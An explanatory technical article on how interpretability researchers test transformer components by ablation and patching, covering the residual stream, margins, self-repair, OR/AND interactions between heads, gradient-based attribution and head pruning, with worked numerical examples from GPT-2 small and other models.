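# Redundant and Non-Redundant Pathways in Trained Transformers

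## How a transformer computes, and what it means to remove a part

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Many small parts contribute to that computation, and researchers often study a part by deleting it and running the model again. Often the deletion changes little, and the model still predicts the same token. One conjecture is that a confident prediction may survive a deletion because several parallel pathways support it, while an uncertain one depends on a single chain of parts. Testing this requires knowing what a part contributes, how deleting it affects the rest of the computation, and what scale to measure the damage on.

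### The residual stream

The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. It then keeps one running vector at each token position. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. The stream is just the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

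Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers add vectors to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, transforms a copy of the stream's contents at each, and adds the weighted sum of these copies to the stream at the current position. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and add their outputs independently. An MLP layer processes each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds its output to the stream, so both a whole MLP layer and a single neuron inside it count as components.

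After the last layer the model divides the final vector by a measure of its own size. This is the final normalization (LayerNorm or RMSNorm, depending on the model). It then compares the result with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score, its logit:

$$\text{logit}(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i c_i \cdot u_t$$

Here $c_i$ is what component $i$ added at the last position, $u_t$ is the stored vector for token $t$, and $\sigma$ is the size the normalization divides by. The formula leaves out constant terms and counts the token's own starting vector as a component. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

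As long as $\sigma$ stays fixed, the logit is a sum with one term per component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) bases its measurements on this fact. Several components can therefore raise the logit of the same token. If a head in layer 9 and a neuron in layer 20 both add vectors that point toward "Rome", its logit includes both contributions. Components can also lower a token's logit. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads and neurons that read something from the stream and add its negative.

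The same additivity gives "pathway" a precise meaning, at least in a stripped-down case that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, work through. Take two layers with one head each, and treat each head as a fixed matrix, $W_1$ and $W_2$. With $W_U$ as the matrix of stored token vectors, the output for an input $x$ expands into four terms:

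$$xW_U + xW_1W_U + xW_2W_U + xW_1W_2W_U$$

The first term runs straight from the token to the output. The next two pass through one head each, in parallel, and the last passes through both heads in series. Deleting the first head removes the two terms that pass through it, and whether the model still gives the same answer depends on which terms carried it. In real transformers, attention weights and neurons respond nonlinearly to the residual stream, so removing one term can also change the terms that remain.

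### Margin

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a logit by itself means little. The useful quantity is the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its competitor. In a standard test sentence, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that raises the logits of all names equally does not change the margin.

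Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other measures because components add to logits, not to probabilities. They note that the same 2-logit increase can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. With two candidate tokens, a deletion that lowers the logit difference from 1 to −1 reduces the correct answer's probability from 73% to 27% and flips the prediction, while one that lowers it from 7 to 5 reduces the probability from 99.9% to 99.3%. Measured by probability, the first deletion would seem severe and the second harmless, though both lower the logit difference by 2.

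Margin can shift just because the competitor's logit moved. An intervention that indiscriminately damages the model can also look like an improvement if the model had favoured the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. Margin also differs from confidence, the probability the model gives its top token. "Mary" can have a much higher logit than "John" and still have a modest probability if "the" and "a" are also plausible continuations.

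### Direct, indirect and total effect

Suppose the correct token leads its competitor by 6 logits and an attention head, A, supplies 2 of them. An experimenter deletes A and the lead falls to 5.5. These invented numbers show where the other 1.5 logits could have come from:

| Contribution to the margin | Intact model | Head A deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | +1.0 | +2.0 |
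| A later MLP layer | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Everything else | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Sum, with the old normalization | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Margin, with the new normalization | 6.0 | 5.5 |

Head A's direct effect is 2 logits, the amount the margin would fall if A's output were removed while every other component and the normalization stayed as they were in the intact run. Its total effect is 0.5 logits, the amount the margin falls once later components have recomputed their outputs from the altered stream. McGrath and colleagues define the indirect effect as the change in the margin when A's own output is kept but the later components are set to the values they would take if A were removed. In the table, this is a gain of 1.4 logits, with 1.0 from head B and 0.4 from an MLP layer that now subtracts less.

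A direct loss of 2 and an indirect gain of 1.4 make a loss of 0.6, but the measured loss is 0.5. The 0.1 difference comes from the normalization. Removing A's vector makes the final stream slightly smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows a little. This step multiplies the whole sum, so its effect can't be assigned to any single row. Such remainders are normal. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of changing a model's input splits into a part that flows only through a given component, a part that flows only around it, and an interaction that depends on both. The interaction disappears when the rest of the computation is linear up to a constant, which is rarely true in a trained transformer.

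Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the correct logit minus the change in the deleted head's direct effect. Applying this to the margin here gives −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 logits. They count the part due to normalization as repair.

Deleting a component also disrupts later components that use its output, which can make the total effect larger than the direct effect. This happens in early layers, which have large total effects and almost no direct ones because their outputs matter mainly as input to later layers. In much of the rest of the network, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect because later layers partly compensated for the deletion. They named this the Hydra effect.

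### What replaces the deleted output

Later layers take a vector as input, so deleting a component always means replacing its output with another vector. Researchers call this ablation, and the result depends on the replacement they choose.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that this value is arbitrary, since nothing suggests that a component's neutral output is zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later ones into abnormal states. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, which keeps whatever those inputs have in common. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, chosen at random. A single replacement of this kind can be unrepresentative,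 so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm that ablating a component can do. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that did not occur in training. Only deletion bears on whether the model needed the component. To measure deletion with less spoofing, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task. A constant carries no information about the input, so any further loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. They compared the methods on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads.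 For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation.

If that holds beyond one task in one small model, most of the damage in ordinary ablation studies has little to do with missing information, and such studies will tend to overstate how much a model depends on each part. Ablation can also understate this dependence. Mean and optimal ablation both preserve anything a component writes identically on every prompt of the task, so a component with a constant but necessary output looks dispensable. Zero ablation can also hide a component's contribution. In Pythia-160M, a small open research model, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a last-layer head could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been supporting that token. No other component could have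 compensated, and the logit rose because the normalization had changed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how much an ablation changes a component's signal. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the asserted fact, and place every replacement value for a component on one scale, where +1 is the intact value, 0 carries no signal either way, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. Zero ablation and mean ablation land at a different point on this scale for every prompt. Someone who deletes the same head on confident and uncertain prompts and compares the losses may therefore be comparing ablations of different strengths.

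Activation patching gives the experimenter more control over what changes. In the version Heimersheim and Nanda describe, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves a component's output. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the component's output with the saved one, and measure the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the patch tests only for the landmark's identity. Patching in the output from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the language.

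The direction of the patch can also change the result considerably. Noising inserts an output from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one, which tests whether the clean output is needed to keep the answer. Denoising inserts a clean output into a corrupted run, which tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both for a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, over 1,000 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts in which the corrupted version used three unrelated names. Restoring the head in the corrupted run raised the margin by 2.58 logits on average, while corrupting it in the clean run lowered the margin by only 0.29. (In the literature on causal mediation, the second figure is called an *indirect* effect, meaning the effect of the input by way of the head. It is the total effect of the head itself.) The head can therefore contribute a lot to the answer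 when the rest of the model has the wrong input, even though corrupting it makes little difference when the rest has the right one.

### Robustness, redundancy, self-repair and spare capacity

Suppose we delete a head and "Rome" is still the model's top prediction after "The Colosseum is in". The prediction is then robust to that deletion. Robustness describes only the output and doesn't establish why the prediction stayed the same.

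An answer may survive the deletion of a head simply because its margin was wide. If "Rome" led by 6 logits and the deleted head supplied 2 of them, "Rome" still leads by 4 even if nothing compensates. Confident predictions usually have wide margins, so they would survive more deletions of this size even in a model with no duplication. A count of surviving answers therefore cannot by itself support the conjecture about parallel pathways.

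Redundancy is a stronger condition, requiring that a second pathway can sustain the behaviour without the first. Suppose two heads each add 3 logits to the correct answer's margin and the rest of the model subtracts 1. The intact margin is 5. Removing either head leaves it at 2, and removing both leaves it at −1, which flips the answer. No component adjusts to the removals. Each head has a total effect of 3 logits on the margin, which we would miss if we recorded only whether the answer was right. Philosophers call such a case overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability methods systematically miss causes of this kind because they count something as a cause only if removing it changes the effect. If both heads feed a later component that already responds at full strength to one of them, removing the other barely changes even the margin.

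Self-repair is a change in later components, after an ablation, that offsets part of the loss. The weights stay fixed, and later components apply the same functions to a different stream, without detecting any damage. Self-repair does not establish redundancy. In the table above, head B's extra logit might come from a pathway that could produce the answer unaided, but the MLP layer helped only by subtracting less, which could not produce "Rome" by itself. Redundancy can also exist without self-repair, as in the example of the two heads with 3 logits each.

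A head may also have done nothing for this prediction, which makes it spare capacity for this behaviour. Rushing and Nanda observed that large direct effects are sparse, so the same head may still matter on other prompts.

A redundant head can be hard to distinguish from an idle one. Redundant heads that write straight to the output can be identified by their direct effects, but further upstream, redundant and idle heads can both have direct and total effects near zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) emphasises that a component's importance can depend on what else is missing. The experimenter therefore has to delete a second component along with the first and check whether the model now gets the answer wrong.

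## How to tell parallel pathways from a single chain

Deleting two components together, as well as each alone, shows how they combine. Suppose components A and B together produce an output of 1, and the output falls to 0 when both are gone. In an OR arrangement, either component can produce the full output alone. In an AND arrangement, the output needs both. In an adder, each supplies half. The losses from deleting A, B and the pair tell these apart:

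| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Adder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction between two components is the damage from deleting both minus the sum of the damage from deleting each alone. It is positive when either component is enough (OR), because the damage appears only when both are deleted, and negative when both are needed (AND), because the sum counts the same damage twice. A serial chain gives the AND pattern, since deleting B does no further harm once A is gone. Two parallel heads give the same pattern if they feed a neuron that responds only when both are active, so a negative interaction doesn't show that one component comes after the other.

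*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds all three arrangements in a toy transformer. Two attention heads feed a unit that uses ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If each head supplies 1 when present and $x$ is their sum, a unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ outputs 1 when both heads are present and 0 when either is missing, which is AND. A unit that computes $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ outputs 1 when one or both heads are present, which is OR. A unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ adds the two inputs. The heads are the same in all three cases, so whether they are redundant depends on the unit they feed.

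It also depends on the scale of measurement. The two heads that each added 3 logits to a margin of 5 are an adder on the margin, but in terms of correct answers they show the OR pattern, since only the joint deletion loses the answer. An interaction of zero on the margin therefore does not rule out redundancy. It shows only that the loss from deleting one head was the same with or without the other. (Probabilities add a distortion of their own, because softmax flattens out near certainty.)

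### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Noising and denoising both find adders, but noising misses OR arrangements. If the experimenter corrupts only one of A and B in a clean run, the other still carries the clean signal and the output stays at 1. Denoising finds both OR components because restoring either one in a corrupted run restores the output. However, it misses AND arrangements because restoring one component doesn't change the output while the other is still corrupted.

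In a strict relay, where B only passes on what it receives from A, restoring A also restores the answer because B recomputes from a clean input. Denoising misses a step in a chain only when a later step also depends on an input that is still corrupted. This is common in real transformers because later heads read the whole residual stream.

Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising. Chen and colleagues work out what three families of them do with an OR arrangement:

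- Greedy search tests connections one at a time and permanently removes those with little effect. It removes A, which makes B indispensable, so the circuit keeps whichever of the two the search reached last.
- Methods that learn a mask over all connections also keep one, because a second adds size without improving the match to the model. The mask's starting values decide which one survives.
- Gradient-based estimates rate each connection while all the others are intact, and so find neither.

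Their remedy is to run the search in both directions. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and adder if both do. They tested this in GPT-2 small with one algorithm from each family on three tasks: the John-and-Mary task, choosing a later year, and choosing between "herself" and "themselves". For circuits with the same number of connections, removing a combined circuit damaged the model's predictions more than removing a noising-only circuit, as one would expect if noising had left spare OR paths in the model. Repeated searches also agreed more closely when they combined both directions. With the mask-learning algorithm on the John-and-Mary task, two noising-only circuits of 1,000 connections differed in about 90 more places than two combined circuits did.

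A comparison with an earlier, independent analysis of the John-and-Mary circuit gives better evidence that the labels are meaningful. The OR connections into a given component came almost entirely from heads with the same function in that analysis, while the AND connections typically came from heads with different functions.

The labels depend on cutoffs. A connection may be missing from the denoising circuit just because it ranked slightly too low. If the noising circuit is larger, some adder connections will appear only there and be mislabelled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of connections. When they compared a noising circuit of 100 connections with denoising circuits of 60 to 140, mislabelling was acceptably low if the sizes were about equal. The proportions still varied with the algorithm. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three types,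 while the other two algorithms found far fewer OR connections. The method therefore gives no stable estimate of how much of a model is redundant. The combined circuits also did not reproduce the model's behaviour better than noising-only circuits, which is unsurprising because one path through an OR arrangement is enough to reproduce it.

Parallel pathways are harder to find when each has several necessary parts. Suppose the output needs either A and B together or C and D together, and each of the four takes its information straight from the prompt. Corrupting A has no effect because C and D still work. Restoring A in a corrupted run has no effect either, because B is still corrupted. Patching one component at a time, in either direction, therefore shows no effect for any of the four. Deleting pairs of components reveals the structure, because the output survives the loss of A and B but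 not the loss of A and C. Chen and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that the component where the inputs meet connects directly to the output.

### More than two components

The interaction generalizes to any number of components. Let $L(S)$ be the loss from deleting a set $S$, with $L(\emptyset)=0$. The interaction of a set $T$ is an alternating sum over all its subsets, known as a Möbius sum:

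$$I(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}L(R)$$

The term for a single component is the loss from patching it alone, and the term for a pair is the interaction in the table. The term for three components is the triple loss, minus the three pair losses, plus the three single losses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the loss from patching a set equals the sum of these terms over all its non-empty subsets.

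Testing only pairs can miss redundancy among three or more components. If any one of three components can produce the output alone, deleting one or two of them causes no loss, so every single loss and pair interaction is zero. An experimenter who stopped at pairs would conclude that all three were unused. The loss appears only in the triple term, $I(ABC)=+1$. The sign of this term is less informative than the sign of a pair interaction, because the triple term is also $1-3+3=+1$ when the output needs all three components. Only the single and pair terms distinguish the two cases.

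A full decomposition of $n$ components needs a run for every subset, or $2^n$ runs in all. For the 26 heads in the published John-and-Mary circuit, this is about 67 million runs per prompt. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, it is about $2\times10^{43}$. Testing all 10,296 pairs of those 144 heads is feasible, while triples number 487,344. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider the exact calculation intractable for the models researchers most want to study. In practice, researchers test only pairs, treat groups of heads as single components, or use conditional co-ablation to test components with others already removed.

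Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed pair interactions for the first four MLP layers of GPT-2 small (MLPs 0 to 3). The task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the ending should be above 32. They measured the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. MLP 0 had negative interactions with each of the other three layers, which fits earlier work that described these layers mostly as a chain. MLPs 1 and 2 had a positive interaction with each other. Ablating MLP 1 cost 0.374 logits, ablating MLP 2 cost 0.517, and ablating both cost 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate losses. The two layers therefore overlap, although that sum is still about four-fifths of the joint loss. MLP 1 is also chained to MLP 0, so a component can be redundant with one component and in series with another.

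Two components can also interact positively without being redundant. One head in layer 10 pushes the John-and-Mary answer toward the wrong name, and corrupting it raises the margin by 1.25 logits. If a particular head in layer 8 is already corrupted, the gain is only 0.62. The interaction is therefore +0.63, yet neither head can replace the other. The layer-10 head lowers the margin less when the layer-8 head is corrupted. Diagnosing redundancy requires checking that both components support the answer and that each supports it more when the other is corrupted.

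Negative interactions can be misleading in the same way. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 26 circuit heads together, the margin fell by 4.75 logits, but when they corrupted all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit contributed 1.44 logits while the circuit was intact. Once the circuit was corrupted, they pushed the output toward the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raised the margin by 1.08. The interaction between the two groups was −2.52. In a chain, corrupting the outside heads would have made no difference once the circuit was corrupted.

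### The interaction inside a single patching result

Patching one head already involves an interaction, between the head and the signal that flows around it. It equals the denoising effect minus the noising effect. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract in the other order for single heads, so their figures have the opposite sign.)

This explains why restoring the layer-9 head in the John-and-Mary task had a much larger effect than corrupting it. The difference of 2.28 logits is an OR-like interaction. Among the 144 heads, this one ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising. A head in layer 5 shows the reverse. Corrupting it lowers performance by 1.08 logits, the second-largest effect by noising, but restoring it raises performance by only 0.02. This head helps detect that a name has occurred twice, and a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names has no repetition for it to detect. The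 sign of the difference between the two effects shows whether a head mostly overlaps with the rest of the model or depends on it, but not which other components are involved.

The size of the interaction depends partly on the experimenter's choice of prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the bound

$$|I|\le\|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far the corruption moves the head's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything around the head, and the last factor measures how sharply the later computation curves between the patched runs. If the corrupted prompt barely differs from the clean one, the interaction is small whatever the model is like.

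The measurements follow this pattern. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising gave almost identical rankings of the heads when the corruption changed one word from singular to plural, with a rank correlation of 0.996 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). On the John-and-Mary task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced them with unrelated ones. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

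A circuit-finding method can do well on artificial test models and still fail on a trained model with redundant heads. Researchers check some methods on small transformers compiled from written programs, whose true circuits they know in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component.

### Gradients and redundancy

Patching every component separately takes a lot of compute because each one needs its own forward pass. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching instead estimates each component's effect by multiplying the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the activation, by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every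 component.

A gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes. In Chen and colleagues' OR unit, two active heads give $x=2$, where the output is flat, so the gradient for each head is zero even though deleting both heads would destroy the output.

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradients with ablations in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of integers. Each model had four layers and 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLP layers). Ye trained the models on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Ye ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and by importance, measured as the drop in accuracy under mean ablation. The mean correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 across nine reversal models but only 0.27 across ten sorting models, one of which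 had a correlation of −0.18.

Ye attributes much of the failure to redundancy. On sorting, some components had large gradients but little effect when removed, and most of these were in the early layers. Deleting one of them reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while deleting them jointly reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage predicted from single deletions, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average single loss, and the additive prediction is the sum of the single losses. If the joint deletion removed two components, the ratio would be about 7. The results also varied widely between models. One lost an average of 9 points per single deletion and 14 jointly, which is little evidence of redundancy. Another gained an average of half a point per single deletion and lost 73 points jointly.

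The accuracy measure may account for some of the excess. Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was right. Two deletions that each slightly narrow the logit margins could therefore leave most lists correct when made separately but not when made together, even if their effects on the logits were additive.

Ye concludes that gradients overvalue the early components. An equally good reading is that single ablations undervalue them, since deleting them together shows that the model relied on them as a group. Unlike the gradients in attribution patching, Ye's measure sensitivity to small changes in the weights, and they can be large for a redundant component where the OR unit's slope is zero. The experiment shows that the size of a weight gradient is a poor guide to what one can safely delete, but not that attribution patching fails in the same way.

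### How attention can hide a lost key

Gradient-based estimates of a component's importance are especially unreliable when its effect passes through attention. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can attend to. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head uses these to take a weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions. A component that affects the output only through a key or query can look unimportant for two reasons.

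The gradient may be a bad estimate of a large effect. Suppose one position's attention score is 7 higher than the only other position's, so its weight is 0.999. Replacing its key lowers the score by 10, and the weight falls to 0.05. But the slope at the original score is about 0.0009, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.009. To correct this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights with the replaced key or query and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all keys and queries together, the correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B, an open research model, it recovered most of the important keys and queries that attribution patching had missed.

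The AtP\* method includes a second correction for components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A small error in estimating either effect can bring the estimated total close to zero. AtP\* therefore blocks the gradient through each layer in turn and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. For two of the neurons this correction recovered, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, so later layers were offsetting most of the direct effect. Neither correction solves the OR problem, because AtP\* estimates the effect of corrupting one component in a clean run, and that effect is zero for a fully redundant component.

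In the other case, removing one position really does have a small effect, because another position supplies the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. In its example, three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Removing the first position's score shifts its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both scores shifts all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Softmax always redistributes the weight, so no other component has to compensate.

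The gradient vanishes for the same reason. With $a_j$ as the score at position $j$, $s_j$ as its weight, $z$ as the output logit and $g_j$ as the slope of that logit with respect to the weight, Edin and colleagues derive

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

Raising one position's score takes weight away from the other positions. If all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally, every difference $g_j-g_k$ among them is zero, and the gain at one position cancels the loss at the rest.

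GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) changes the backward pass to approximate the effect of removing several scores together. It recomputes softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights and brings in positions whose values differ, so the terms no longer cancel. It also holds the final and intermediate normalizations fixed, which removes the part of self-repair that comes from rescaling. Finally, it halves the gradient attributions for products to correct double counting. For example, if a query of 12 and a key of 15 both depend on the same input, their product is 180, but the gradient attributes 180 to the input through the query and another 180 through the key.

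Edin and colleagues tested several language models and found attention self-repair in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. They looked only at the most influential 1% of attention weights, and the total depends on their thresholds for "similar contribution". In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together did more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each one separately.

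On a public benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure of how much of the model's performance the chosen circuits recover, compared with 0.93 for plain attribution patching and 1.56 for the best earlier gradient method with results on every task. On the benchmark's other measure, GIM did no better than that earlier method. The softmax correction may be the least important of GIM's three corrections. Edin and colleagues removed one correction at a time in a related test that rated input words instead of components. On a set of yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2 2B, GIM scored 0.59 with all three corrections, 0.53 without the softmax correction, 0.37 without the fixed normalizations, and 0.09 without the halving. They also acknowledge that GIM assumes a disturbance affects all the interacting scores together, which is not always true.

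### When the ablation changes the verdict

The choice of replacement value can make one arrangement look like another. Suppose each head in Chen and colleagues' toy model outputs 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and take a prompt on which both output 1. Zero ablation gives the OR and AND patterns described above. Mean ablation replaces each deleted output with 0.5. The OR unit then receives 1.5 after one deletion and 1 after two, and outputs 1 both times, so the two redundant heads appear to have no effect. The AND unit's output falls by 0.5 after one deletion and by 1 after two, as an adder's would. Switching from zero to mean ablation therefore changes the interaction from +1 to 0 in the OR case and from −1 to 0 in the AND case, even though the model is the same.

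Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that scores for how well published circuits reproduce the full model were highly sensitive to apparently minor changes in the ablation method. They concluded that the scores partly reflect the researchers' choices. Later that year, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation as a more principled standard and reported that it yielded smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods.

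Later results suggest that some conclusions depend less on the choice of ablation than others. Ye's correlations on sorting were 0.27 with mean ablation and 0.34 with zero ablation, both far below the figures for reversal. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated their MLP experiment with resample ablation, all six pair interactions kept their signs, but their sizes changed. The overlap between MLPs 2 and 3 fell by about a third, from 0.134 to 0.087 logits.

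Changing the corrupted prompt made a larger difference. When the corrupted prompt used unrelated names, the layer-5 head ranked second under noising in GPT-2 small. When it swapped the two names instead, that head and the three others of its type dropped out of the top 26, because the prompt still contained a repeated name and so their output hardly changed.

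## How much of a trained transformer can be removed

In the year before the transformer appeared, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted parts of trained image classifiers. These were residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running total, much as transformer layers add to the residual stream. With input $y_0$ and three blocks, the output is

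$$y_3=y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big)+f_3\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2(y_0+f_1(y_0))\big)$$

Information can pass through each block or around it, so a network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths from input to output, and deleting one block removes half of them. VGG, an older design without residual connections, has a single path that passes through every layer.

The main residual network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and classified small photographs. Deleting any one block made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the effect was modest. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. When Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks from the residual network, or shuffled their order, the error rate rose smoothly. After ten deletions it was still around 20%, although only $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths remained,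 about one in a thousand (the paper gives one in a million). They concluded that the paths depend little on one another and behave like an ensemble, a group of models that vote on the answer.

A network that simply adds up its blocks' contributions would also decline smoothly, because each deletion would narrow the correct class's margin a little. The number of paths is also a poor guide to how many of them carry useful information, because paths share blocks and most are too long to learn much. Over 95% of them pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but paths through more than about 20 blocks contributed almost no gradient during training.

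### Pruning attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from two trained transformers without retraining them. One was a translation model, with an encoder that reads English and a decoder that writes French. The other was BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They zeroed the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder one at a time and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight removals changed the score significantly, and four of those raised it.

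Michel and colleagues call most of the heads redundant, meaning that removing any one of them leaves the model's performance about the same. That definition also covers heads that do nothing.

Their published scores allow a rough test for overlap. In the encoder's first layer, the changes from removing each of the sixteen heads separately add up to a loss of 0.40 BLEU. Removing all but the best head at once lowered the score by 1.31. Whichever head they kept, the separate losses of the other fifteen add up to at most 0.51, so the joint removal lowered the score by more than twice as much as the separate removals combined. This positive interaction suggests that some of these heads could compensate for one another. But the single-head changes are small enough for noise to matter, and the model still translated well without all fifteen.

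Most layers in both models still worked adequately with only one head. The main exception was the last layer of the attention from decoder to encoder, where keeping a single head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points. All information about the English sentence reaches the decoder through this type of attention, which makes it a natural bottleneck, but that doesn't explain why the damage was so concentrated in the last of its six layers. When Michel and colleagues removed heads across the whole model, starting with the least important, they could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply when they removed more.

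Average accuracy after pruning cannot distinguish a head with a substitute from a head that rarely does anything. If a head is indispensable for one sentence in 200 and idle for the rest, removing it lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Michel and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the removal of single heads on text from other domains. The effects on the two test sets correlated at above 0.5, so the important heads were largely the same. An unimportant head could still have been idle on both. Later papers nonetheless often treat such pruning results as evidence of redundancy. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), for example, cites the 2019 studies as "indicating redundancy".

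The ambiguity persists even when researchers know exactly what a model has to learn. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model with $H$ heads and a task that depends on $F$ hidden features. Pruning could remove about $H-F$ heads with little loss, leaving roughly one per feature. That count would be the same whether the surplus heads duplicated other heads or did nothing.

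### Retraining after pruning

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share of heads, but they kept training the model as they did so. They put an adjustable gate on each of the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translation model and added a penalty for open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU. On film and television subtitles, which are simpler to translate, they removed all but four heads and lost 0.25 BLEU.

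Heads with identifiable functions, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject, were pruned last. As pruning continued, some of these functions moved to other heads, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. Voita and colleagues had frozen the decoder's weights so that it could not take over functions from the encoder, but functions could still move between heads within the encoder. The ten-head model may therefore rely on routes that did not exist in the original.

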